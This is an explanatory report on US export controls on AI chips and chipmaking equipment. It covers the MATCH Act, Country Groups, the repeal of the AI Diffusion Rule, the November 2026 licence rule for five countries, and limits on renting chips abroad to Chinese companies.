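Supporters have tried since the summer to add the bill to Congress's annual defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a plan to include it with two other measures on AI chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on 3 December, around the time his committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about smuggling to China.

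On 8 December a senior House Republican published the text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. McGuire told them that negotiators had softened the Act but that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced machines that China can buy today. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban, and that allies would have 150 days to align.

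The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), published on 9 December, describes Congress as on track to pass the measures within days. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act. The Senate must also pass the defence bill and the president must sign it. If he signs it before the end of December and the deadline is 150 days, the Netherlands and Japan will have until about the end of May 2027.

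### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely, partly because Huawei publishes no production figures. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

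One reason for the difference is that Huawei did not depend only on Chinese factories. According to CSIS, TSMC made more than two million Ascend 910B processors for an intermediary before anyone realised that they were going to Huawei. Each 910C combines two of these processors, so they were enough for about a million 910Cs, or five years of production at Kessler's rate. Equipment controls can't prevent such sales, which depend on whether a foreign manufacturer knows who will receive its chips.

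Even 600,000 chips would be a modest number by Nvidia's standards. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Nvidia's B300 about 2,250 trillion, so Huawei's planned output for 2026 would equal a little over 200,000 B300s in computing power. Huawei would also make fewer chips that year than the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved for China in about six months, most of which are more powerful than a 910C.

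Equipment is probably the main reason for the gap, but not the only one. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2024 the United States stopped South Korean companies from selling it separately to China. Some analysts think memory now limits Huawei more than processors do. CXMT is trying to make high-bandwidth memory in China, which requires through-silicon via machines that the MATCH Act would restrict.

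### Why sales of machines rose

Equipment makers' sales to China rose sharply after the controls began. The industry association SEMI recorded sales of about $28 billion in China in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion over the same period, or from 14% to 36% of its total. In their 2024 financial years, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron each made about 37% to 44% of their sales there.

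Rising equipment sales to China don't prove that the controls failed. China was building factories for older kinds of chips, which most of the rules didn't cover, and its companies bought early because they expected further restrictions. But machines, especially Dutch ones, went into Chinese factories faster than they would have if the three governments had acted on the same day. Chen and Tozzi expect China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of these older chips, which are used in cars and refrigerators as well as weapons.

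The rush has since eased, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. A servicing ban could work faster, since IO+ also reports that the output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. No one has tested that estimate, and Chinese engineers would have a strong incentive to learn to maintain the machines themselves.

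### Where chipmakers build advanced factories

Outside China, the most advanced factories are still concentrated in Taiwan, though governments have paid heavily to attract some of them.

| Place | Factory | Process | Public support | Use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2 nm, since late 2025 | Tax credits | Future AI processors |
| United States | TSMC, Phoenix | 4 nm, since late 2024 | Up to $6.6 billion in grants, plus tax credits | Nvidia's Blackwell processors |
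| United States | Samsung, Taylor | 2 nm planned | Up to $4.75 billion in grants, plus tax credits | AI chips for Tesla planned |
| Japan | Rapidus, Chitose | 2 nm, mass production planned for 2027 | More than ¥1.7 trillion | Possible |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Cheongju | High-bandwidth memory | Tax credits | Memory for AI chips |
| Germany | TSMC and partners, Dresden | 12 to 28 nm, planned for 2027 | About €5 billion | Little, mostly car and industrial chips |

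Equipment controls explain very little about this list. Factories in Arizona, Taiwan, Dresden and Kumamoto can all get ASML's machines, so the controls don't favour one of these places over another. TSMC also announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and its first Japanese one in November 2021, before the American rules of October 2022. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which pays for the US grants, two months before those rules. Customers also wanted a source of chips outside Taiwan in case of a Chinese attack, and the threat of American tariffs has since given TSMC another reason to build in the United States.

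Subsidies have limits too. Germany offered Intel nearly €10 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled it in July 2025 because it didn't have enough customers. TSMC's Arizona factory had Apple and Nvidia as customers, but its first Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a subsidised factory can move one stage of production without moving the rest. Taiwan's government also wants to keep TSMC's newest processes at home, and it may restrict what the company does abroad. Such a control on technology going to friendly countries could do more to keep the best factories in Taiwan than any rule about China.

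The effect of equipment controls is much clearer for foreign companies that already have factories in China. SK Hynix considered installing EUV machines at its memory factory in Wuxi, but US officials objected and the company has kept the machines in South Korea. Samsung has a large flash memory factory in Xi'an, and TSMC has a smaller plant in Nanjing. Until the end of 2025, all three companies had standing US permission to bring in equipment. The US government then replaced that permission with annual approvals and said it would let the companies keep the factories running but not expand or upgrade them. The companies will therefore almost certainly make their next generations of chips elsewhere.

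CHIPS Act subsidies also act as controls, because a company that accepts a grant may not substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years. TSMC and Samsung would probably have avoided such an expansion anyway, given the equipment rules, but the condition would remain even if a later president relaxed those rules.

### Do the controls work?

Chen and Tozzi call equipment controls the most decisive way to limit China's ability to make chips. They say the results so far have been disappointing because each ally acted at a different time and kept its own licensing policy, so Chinese buyers went wherever the rules were weakest. They back a small chip regime modelled on CoCom, along with the STRIDE Act, a bill that would require American diplomats to coordinate controls with allies. They see the MATCH Act as the penalty for allies who refuse. A US trade agreement with Taiwan offers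 another model, in which Taiwan received better access to the American market and agreed to write the Foreign Direct Product Rule into its own law.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but argues that they can't secure lasting American leadership. He would keep restrictions narrow and combine them with steady investment in American innovation. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* is more critical. It argues that Chinese factories no longer trust American suppliers and are replacing American machines with Chinese, Japanese and European ones, so American companies lose the revenue that pays for their research. Dassen makes a similar argument for ASML, though he has an obvious interest in it.

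Supporters of controls answer that China wanted its own equipment long before 2022. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) describes self-reliance as longstanding Communist Party doctrine rather than a response to American policy. This is less true of Chinese chipmakers than of the government, which set up its first large chip fund in 2014. SMIC and YMTC used to prefer foreign machines because they worked better, and inexperienced Chinese toolmakers had trouble getting serious customers to test their products. After October 2022, those customers needed the Chinese toolmakers to succeed. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment in new production lines.

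Sales figures fit this account. Revenue at NAURA, China's largest equipment maker, doubled from about 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024, while the Chinese equipment market grew by about 75%. NAURA grew faster than the market, but much of its growth came from a building boom that also increased its foreign rivals' sales. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* puts China's self-sufficiency in chip equipment at only 13.6% in 2024, against a target of roughly 50% for 2025. Other estimates for 2024 are higher, partly because analysts disagree about what to count.

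Chinese companies sell competitive machines for etching and cleaning, but have found lithography much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototypes to mass production, though the Chinese team already knows that the method works and reportedly includes former ASML engineers.

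This evidence supports controls on EUV more strongly than a ban on all equipment. China has no substitute for EUV machines and is years from making one, so refusing to sell them sets its chipmakers back a great deal and does little to spur a development effort that it would make anyway. For etching machines, where a Chinese supplier is nearly good enough, a ban may mainly shift customers to that supplier from its competitors. Immersion DUV falls between the two. China can't yet make these machines in quantity but already has many of them, so the defence bill's terms on servicing may matter more than the ban on sales.

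## Which countries can import AI chips without a US licence?

Most countries can import advanced AI chips without a US licence. As of December 2026, US law requires one for about 45 countries and territories in certain US Country Groups, including China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also requires one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added in November. In the United Arab Emirates, whether a licence is required depends on the buyer. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is. The requirement doesn't depend on Wassenaar membership, since Russia is a member that needs a licence and Chile is a non-member that doesn't.

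### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most governments control only exports from their own territory. US export law also applies to American goods after they leave the country, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends it to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip can go from the factory to a data centre without entering the United States.

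The rule has several versions. According to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2024), each has a product scope, which describes the goods, and a second scope, which describes the destination, use or buyer. In the version for AI chips, as BIS worded it in January 2025, a foreign-made item comes under US law only if it meets both the product scope and the destination scope.

To meet the product scope, a chip must fall under 3A090 or a related entry. It must also be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory with an essential machine that is itself such a product. Nvidia's B300 qualifies on both grounds, because engineers design it with American software and TSMC's factories use American machines. A British company's own AI chip would probably qualify too, since the company would need similar software and a similar factory.

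The US licence requirement covered chip exports to China in 2022 and to several dozen countries in 2023, and it has applied worldwide since January 2025. BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even though it repealed most of the rule that had introduced it, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A chip can be subject to US law without needing a licence. For example, a Norwegian company can import B300s from Taiwan without one, but US law still applies to the chips in Norway. If the company later sells them to a buyer in Vietnam, that sale needs a US licence, even though neither party is American. Foreign companies have good reason to comply, because BIS can cut off their supply of American goods.

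A country can't easily avoid the rule by designing its own chips. TSMC and other manufacturers must presume that certain advanced processors are AI chips under 3A090 unless there is evidence that they aren't. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November rule leaves chip designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

### Which Country Groups matter

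BIS sorts countries into groups that it uses in many of its rules, and a country can belong to several groups. The table uses the August 2026 version of the official list, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

| Group | Who is in it | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Wassenaar members except Malta, Russia and Ukraine | None |
| A:5 | 37 close partners, such as Norway, Japan and India, plus the UAE since July 2026 | Exempt from the licence for D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for the UAE |
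| A:6 | A few other partners, such as Israel, Mexico, Singapore and Taiwan | The same exemption, but Singapore now needs a licence under a separate rule |
| D:1 | Countries of national security concern, such as China, Russia and Vietnam | Licence required |
| D:4 | Countries of missile concern, such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt | Licence required |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Licence required, including for their companies abroad |

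Group A:1 is the only country group that BIS bases on Wassenaar membership. Until 2015 it listed the members of CoCom, which was dissolved in 1994. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) replaced them with Wassenaar's members.

The licence requirement for AI chips covers countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. It does not refer to A:1. Wassenaar membership has some legal effect elsewhere, mainly on paperwork. BIS's *Part 743* requires exporters to report certain sensitive shipments to the US government twice a year, except those going to Wassenaar members.

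Wassenaar members tend to have easier access to AI chips. Of the 42 members, 36 are in A:5, and Malta, Mexico and South Africa are in A:6. Ukraine is in neither, but it isn't in a restricted group either. The other two members are the United States itself and Russia, which is in both D:1 and D:5. The overlap is unsurprising, because the United States tends to trust countries that are its allies or have effective export controls, and most Wassenaar members meet at least one of those criteria.

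Many countries outside Wassenaar have the same access. Chile, Kenya and the Philippines are not in a restricted group, so their companies can generally buy AI chips without a US licence. Israel is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6. The UAE joined A:5 without joining Wassenaar. Joining Wassenaar would therefore not exempt Malaysia from the licence requirement, although stronger Malaysian export controls might persuade BIS to remove it.

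### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the US first applied a Foreign Direct Product Rule to AI chips bound for China, so Nvidia could not avoid the licence requirement by shipping them straight from Taiwan.

A Chinese company could get around this rule by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country, or through a trader who would send them on. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Countries such as Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam and Kazakhstan needed licences for the first time. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most of the added countries and a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau. A Saudi hospital, for example, could expect to get its chips, but only after US officials had reviewed the sale.

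Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a licence for AI chips going to any company, anywhere in the world, that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. ByteDance's subsidiary in Ireland, for example, needs a licence even though an Irish-owned company there does not.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country. It made broader exceptions for some countries than for others. It also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced unpublished AI models.

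BIS argued that chips and models could be stolen or diverted even from an ally, and cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It wanted the largest clusters of chips, which could train the most advanced models, to be where the risk was relatively low. It also accepted that foreign companies needed many chips for the world to benefit from AI.

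The rule divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based there |
| Second | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India | Limited by national and company caps |
| Third | D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

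Wassenaar membership did not entitle a country to a place in the first tier. Of the 42 members, 18 were in the first tier, 23 were in the second and Russia was in the third. Taiwan was in the first tier without being a member. The rule also split the EU, with 10 countries in the first tier and 17 in the second. This was awkward for the single market, and Poland's government objected.

The basic cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under a separate exception for small orders, a company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, which did not count towards the cap. These limits allowed far fewer of the newer chips. An order of 10,000 B300s, with a total of 540 million TPP, would have used 68% of Poland's three-year allowance.

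Companies could apply for higher limits by accepting security requirements. An American cloud company with the broadest approval could build in second-tier countries without counting towards those countries' caps, but it could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them. To put 10,000 B300s in India, it would have needed the equivalent of about 143,000 B300s in total. Only the largest companies could have had that much computing power, so the rule favoured Microsoft and Amazon over smaller competitors.

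### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Formally, a company sending AI chips to Norway still needed a licence or an exception, but BIS had promised not to punish companies that ignored this requirement. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in July, describes what the agency enforced, which was essentially the 2023 system covering country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

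The gap between the regulation's text and how it was applied confused companies, and some wondered whether the promise of May 2025 also covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS said the promise did not cover them. For the year before that guidance, exporters could not tell from the regulation's wording what they had to do.

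BIS was also looking at Malaysia and Thailand. Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* links this attention to a surge in chip shipments and large data-centre investments there, and mentions reports of draft controls. Malaysia responded in July 2025 by requiring companies to notify its government and get a permit before exporting American AI chips.

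BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, removing the caps, the tiers and the controls on model weights from the regulations. Nobody had ever had to obey the caps, so Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, overstates the change by calling it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. The repealing rule also made chips harder to buy in five countries.

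### The five countries

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them between companies within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

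None of the five belongs to Wassenaar, but BIS doesn't give that as a reason for naming them. Singapore was named even though it was in A:6, which had marked it as a partner, and Brazil was named even though it belongs to the international regimes for missile and nuclear exports. Nothing in the rule would stop the Commerce Secretary from naming a Wassenaar member.

The licence requirement does not apply to chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In return, the exporter must send reports to BIS. According to Gayed, these are monthly and the first reporting cycle began on 1 December.

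BIS also threatens to penalise countries whose governments tolerate evasion of the rule. It may restrict imports from those countries, require new chip licences, temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in evasion, or downgrade a country's status in the US export control system. A downgrade could be the most damaging, because Country Groups affect much more than AI chips. If BIS moved Malaysia into D:1, for example, Malaysian companies could lose licence exceptions for many other electronic goods. The threat applies to every country, not only these five, and gives governments a reason to police their traders.

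BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release, in which it said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered the rule and drafted it themselves. BIS normally writes its own rules, so the wording suggests that other parts of the government had taken over the policy, or that BIS wanted people to know it had not written this one.

The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licences. But Morrison Foerster reads the 90 days as applying to data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and the limit for shipments already on their way as only 30 days, subject to conditions.

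### One order of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company orders 10,000 B300s, which a manufacturer in Taiwan will deliver in 1,250 servers. US law covers the order because of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so the exporter has to check the destination, the buyer and the use. Assume the buyer has no Chinese parent, is not on a US blacklist and will not use the chips for weapons or rent them to Chinese companies. Taiwan's export rules apply separately.

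| Destination | Local buyer | US cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No US licence | No US licence |
| India | No US licence | No US licence |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless BIS has approved the buyer | No licence if BIS has approved the company |
| Malaysia | Licence | No licence, but the exporter must report to BIS |

Norway is in A:5 and not in any restricted group, so neither buyer needs a licence. The Norwegian company should keep records of where the chips are, because it may need permission to resell them abroad. Norway would also have been in the first tier under the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal makes little difference to it.

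**India.** An Indian buyer also needs no licence, so a company can avoid the US licence requirement by moving a planned data centre from Malaysia to India. This is possible only because BIS has not restricted India. In January 2025, BIS put India in the second tier even though it is a Wassenaar member, and an order of this size would have used most of India's basic cap.

In July 2026 BIS moved the **United Arab Emirates** from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, in recognition of its export controls and its military and commercial ties with the United States. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept it for every buyer not on a special list of approved recipients, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also describes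 the approval of named companies. The summary of the November rule mentions no change to this policy.

A UAE ministry can therefore order the 10,000 chips without a licence, but a state-owned company does not count as part of the government. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, are approved, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Another Emirati company, MGX, is not exempt, but applications involving it will be reviewed favourably, according to the Federal Register notice. An ordinary private company in Dubai has to apply for a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list.

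American companies also have to be on the list. Amazon, Apple and xAI are, and their approval covers their subsidiaries in the UAE. An American cloud company that isn't on the list would need a licence or BIS's approval to receive the chips in Abu Dhabi, but would need neither in Malaysia.

A Malaysian company has to apply for a licence to import AI servers. The 2023 rule presumed approval for countries outside D:5 and Macau, but BIS now says that Malaysia and four other countries present an "unacceptable risk of diversion", so the company shouldn't count on a quick approval. Amazon or Microsoft can import the same servers into Malaysia without a licence, as long as the exporter files its reports.

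Many data centres don't fit clearly into either category. A Malaysian company might buy 1,250 AI servers, put them in its own building and rent them all to Microsoft. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". In this case the consignee is Malaysian and the end user is arguably American. The "or" suggests that an American end user may be enough, but the company would be wise to ask BIS before shipping the servers.

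### Are these the right five countries?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence. Singapore is a trading hub, and Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries, but that does not show that their governments tolerate smuggling. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but it could still explain how a country could get off the list, which would give the five governments a clearer reason to cooperate.

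Brazil is the hardest choice to understand. Earlier reports of draft controls concerned Malaysia and Thailand, and Singapore has had well-known investigations into chip sales. In its summary, BIS gives the same one-line reason for all five countries and does not explain why Brazil presents a greater risk than Mexico or the Philippines, where buyers still need no licence.

Smugglers can also change countries, for example by setting up a company in the Philippines if Malaysia becomes difficult. The Commerce Secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries, but some chips would already have gone by the time each country was added. The Diffusion Rule would have dealt with this problem by requiring a licence everywhere, but it would also have involved American officials in a great many harmless sales.

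### What a licence costs and what it can catch

Licence requirements burden buyers mostly through delay and uncertainty, which BIS's official estimates don't include. In its July rule on the UAE, BIS estimated that 50 fewer licence applications a year would save companies 25 hours and $950 in total, counting about half an hour to submit each form. But a Malaysian cloud company that waits three months for its servers may lose a customer to an American competitor that didn't have to apply.

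Complexity is another drawback. One commenter on BIS's 2022 rule said that only a small number of specialists could fully understand it, and that others might refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified parts of the rule. It also defended acting without a long notice period, arguing that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The same argument applies to the November rule, since buyers could have rushed chips into Malaysia while BIS read comments.

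It is less clear whether licences will reduce smuggling. The new rule does not mention Megaspeed, but it appeared during an investigation of that company, which is based in Singapore and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. The 2023 rule already requires a licence for a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent, so critics can fairly ask why BIS did not enforce that rule better before adding another.

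BIS has a good reason to require licences for a whole country, although its summary doesn't spell it out. The ownership rule works only if the seller finds out who owns the buyer, and a buyer who plans to smuggle chips will hide that. A country-wide requirement applies whoever the owner is, so officials can check the company before the chips leave, ask where it will put them and refuse the licence if the answers don't make sense. A buyer can still lie on the application, so the benefit depends on whether BIS has enough staff to investigate applicants and inspect data centres afterwards. Bureaucracy Times also notes that BIS has not said how it will measure success.

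There is a reasonable enforcement case for exempting American companies. BIS can demand records from Microsoft, fine it and prosecute its managers, and Microsoft has far more to lose than a trading company set up last year. But the exemption also helps American companies compete. Gayed, who presents Nvidia as an investment idea in the same article, welcomes the rule because it favours American companies over foreign rivals in five fast-growing markets. A Singaporean or Japanese cloud company with an excellent record gets no exemption in Malaysia, even if it accepts the same reporting duties. If BIS wanted only to prevent diversion, it could exempt any company that passed its checks, as it already does in the UAE.

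## Can a data centre abroad rent AI chips to Chinese companies?

A data centre abroad can rent AI chips to Chinese companies, but since 19 November 2026 it has needed a US licence to do so above a limit of about 760 H100s or 222 B300s. This rule applies in every foreign country, including Wassenaar members. The Wassenaar list and EU law control goods, software and technical knowledge, none of which a customer usually receives when renting computing power.

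### Why renting was not an export

Suppose Alibaba rents 1,000 B300s in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Its engineers in Hangzhou send data and instructions over a network, use the chips to train a model, and download the result. The chips stay in Malaysia, whereas shipping them to China would need a US licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

For years, BIS did not treat providing remote access to computing capacity as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud falls outside US export law. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. It took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download the software or receive controlled technology.

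The 2023 ownership rule closed only part of the gap. Alibaba then needed a licence to buy AI chips for its own data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba.

### What Wassenaar and EU law control

Wassenaar's controls on software and technology apply even without a physical shipment, and in 2006 the members agreed on advice for controlling transfers by email, download or conversation. But a customer who rents an AI chip gets the results of calculations, which aren't on the control list.

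Under EU law, exporting includes sending software or technology outside the EU electronically and making it available electronically to someone outside. A German company that lets a customer in Beijing use listed chip-design software on a server in Frankfurt may therefore need a licence for the software. If the company rents out only the server and the customer brings its own software, the company transfers nothing that is listed. The trained model crosses the border when the customer downloads it, but neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU list has an entry for model weights, and BIS repealed its own in November.

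The EU's rules on technical assistance are the most plausible legal basis for restricting chip rentals. They cover "any other technical service" connected with a listed item, but only if the provider knows or has been warned by officials that the item is meant for certain weapons or military uses. An EU government could perhaps use them against a cloud company that serves a Chinese missile laboratory, but they would not cover an ordinary contract with Alibaba.

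### How section 744.24 works

Section 744.24 of the US export regulations restricts rentals to Chinese companies indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power, whether directly or indirectly, for example through a reseller. Like the ownership rule of 2023, the rule covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

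In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor that sells 5,000 B300s to a new Thai company whose only known customer is in Shenzhen could not safely plead ignorance.

The rule also applies after delivery. US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers in 2025 would therefore need a licence before using them for a large contract with a Chinese company in 2027. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including a company that took no part in the original sale. BIS also gives no exemption for foreign-made servers that contain only a small share of American parts.

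"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, summed over the chips the customers can access. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The rule covers only 3A090 chips and computers that contain them. The H20 is below the 3A090 thresholds, so a Chinese company can apparently rent as many H20s as it likes.

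Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of B300s to select TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, and an operator that sees only that they are in use can't tell which task they are running. It would have to rely on the contract or monitor the customer's work, which many customers would refuse.

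Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which for most would mean losing access to new chips.

BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas it presumes denial for shipments of B300s to China. Renting the newest chips is therefore still easier under the written rules than importing them.

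### How many chips the limit allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number that Chinese customers can use without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Full eight-chip servers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 27 |

The limit is even tighter in practice for companies that train on B300s. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, but developers do much of their training in 8 bits. At 8 bits, 222 B300s perform about 1 million trillion operations per second, while 757 H100s perform about 1.5 million trillion. A customer with B300s therefore gets about a third less training speed under the same limit.

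Large training clusters are far above it. The next table uses published chip counts.

| Cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 259 million | 22 |
| xAI's Colossus, first phase, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1,583 million | 132 |

The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its cluster. The same work would take about five months on 757 H800s. Because the rule limits speed and not the total amount of calculation, a company willing to wait could still train a model like V3 abroad without a licence. It could not realistically train a model on the scale of today's largest, and it would have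 few chips left for the many smaller experiments that developers run first.

The limit is small in dollar terms. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an index that put the rent of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting 222 of them for a year would cost about $14 million.

### What Chinese developers rent, and what they expect to lose

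Chinese companies had come to depend on this market. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that they dominate the rental of data-centre computing power in South-East Asia because the latest American chips are hard to get in China.

The best-known case involves Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation over its Nvidia chips. According to The Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a polemic against the company, cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records that traced about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, to Speedmatrix. If they were all H100s, they would be about 180 times the new limit. Dubitsky also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore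 arm lent Speedmatrix money, with the whole business as collateral. The loan alone would not have brought Speedmatrix under the 2023 ownership rule, because a lender is not a parent company. Under section 744.24, it matters who uses the chips, regardless of who owns the operator.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. That is a worst case, because Moonshot could still rent below the limit, apply for licences, use Chinese chips or try to obtain H200s, which BIS has approved for some Chinese buyers.

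Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. The rule can't explain much of that delay, since it took effect only on the 19th. One source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same source thought the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches others three or four times its size. More efficient designs like this would reduce the rule's effect. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors under pressure from the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation.

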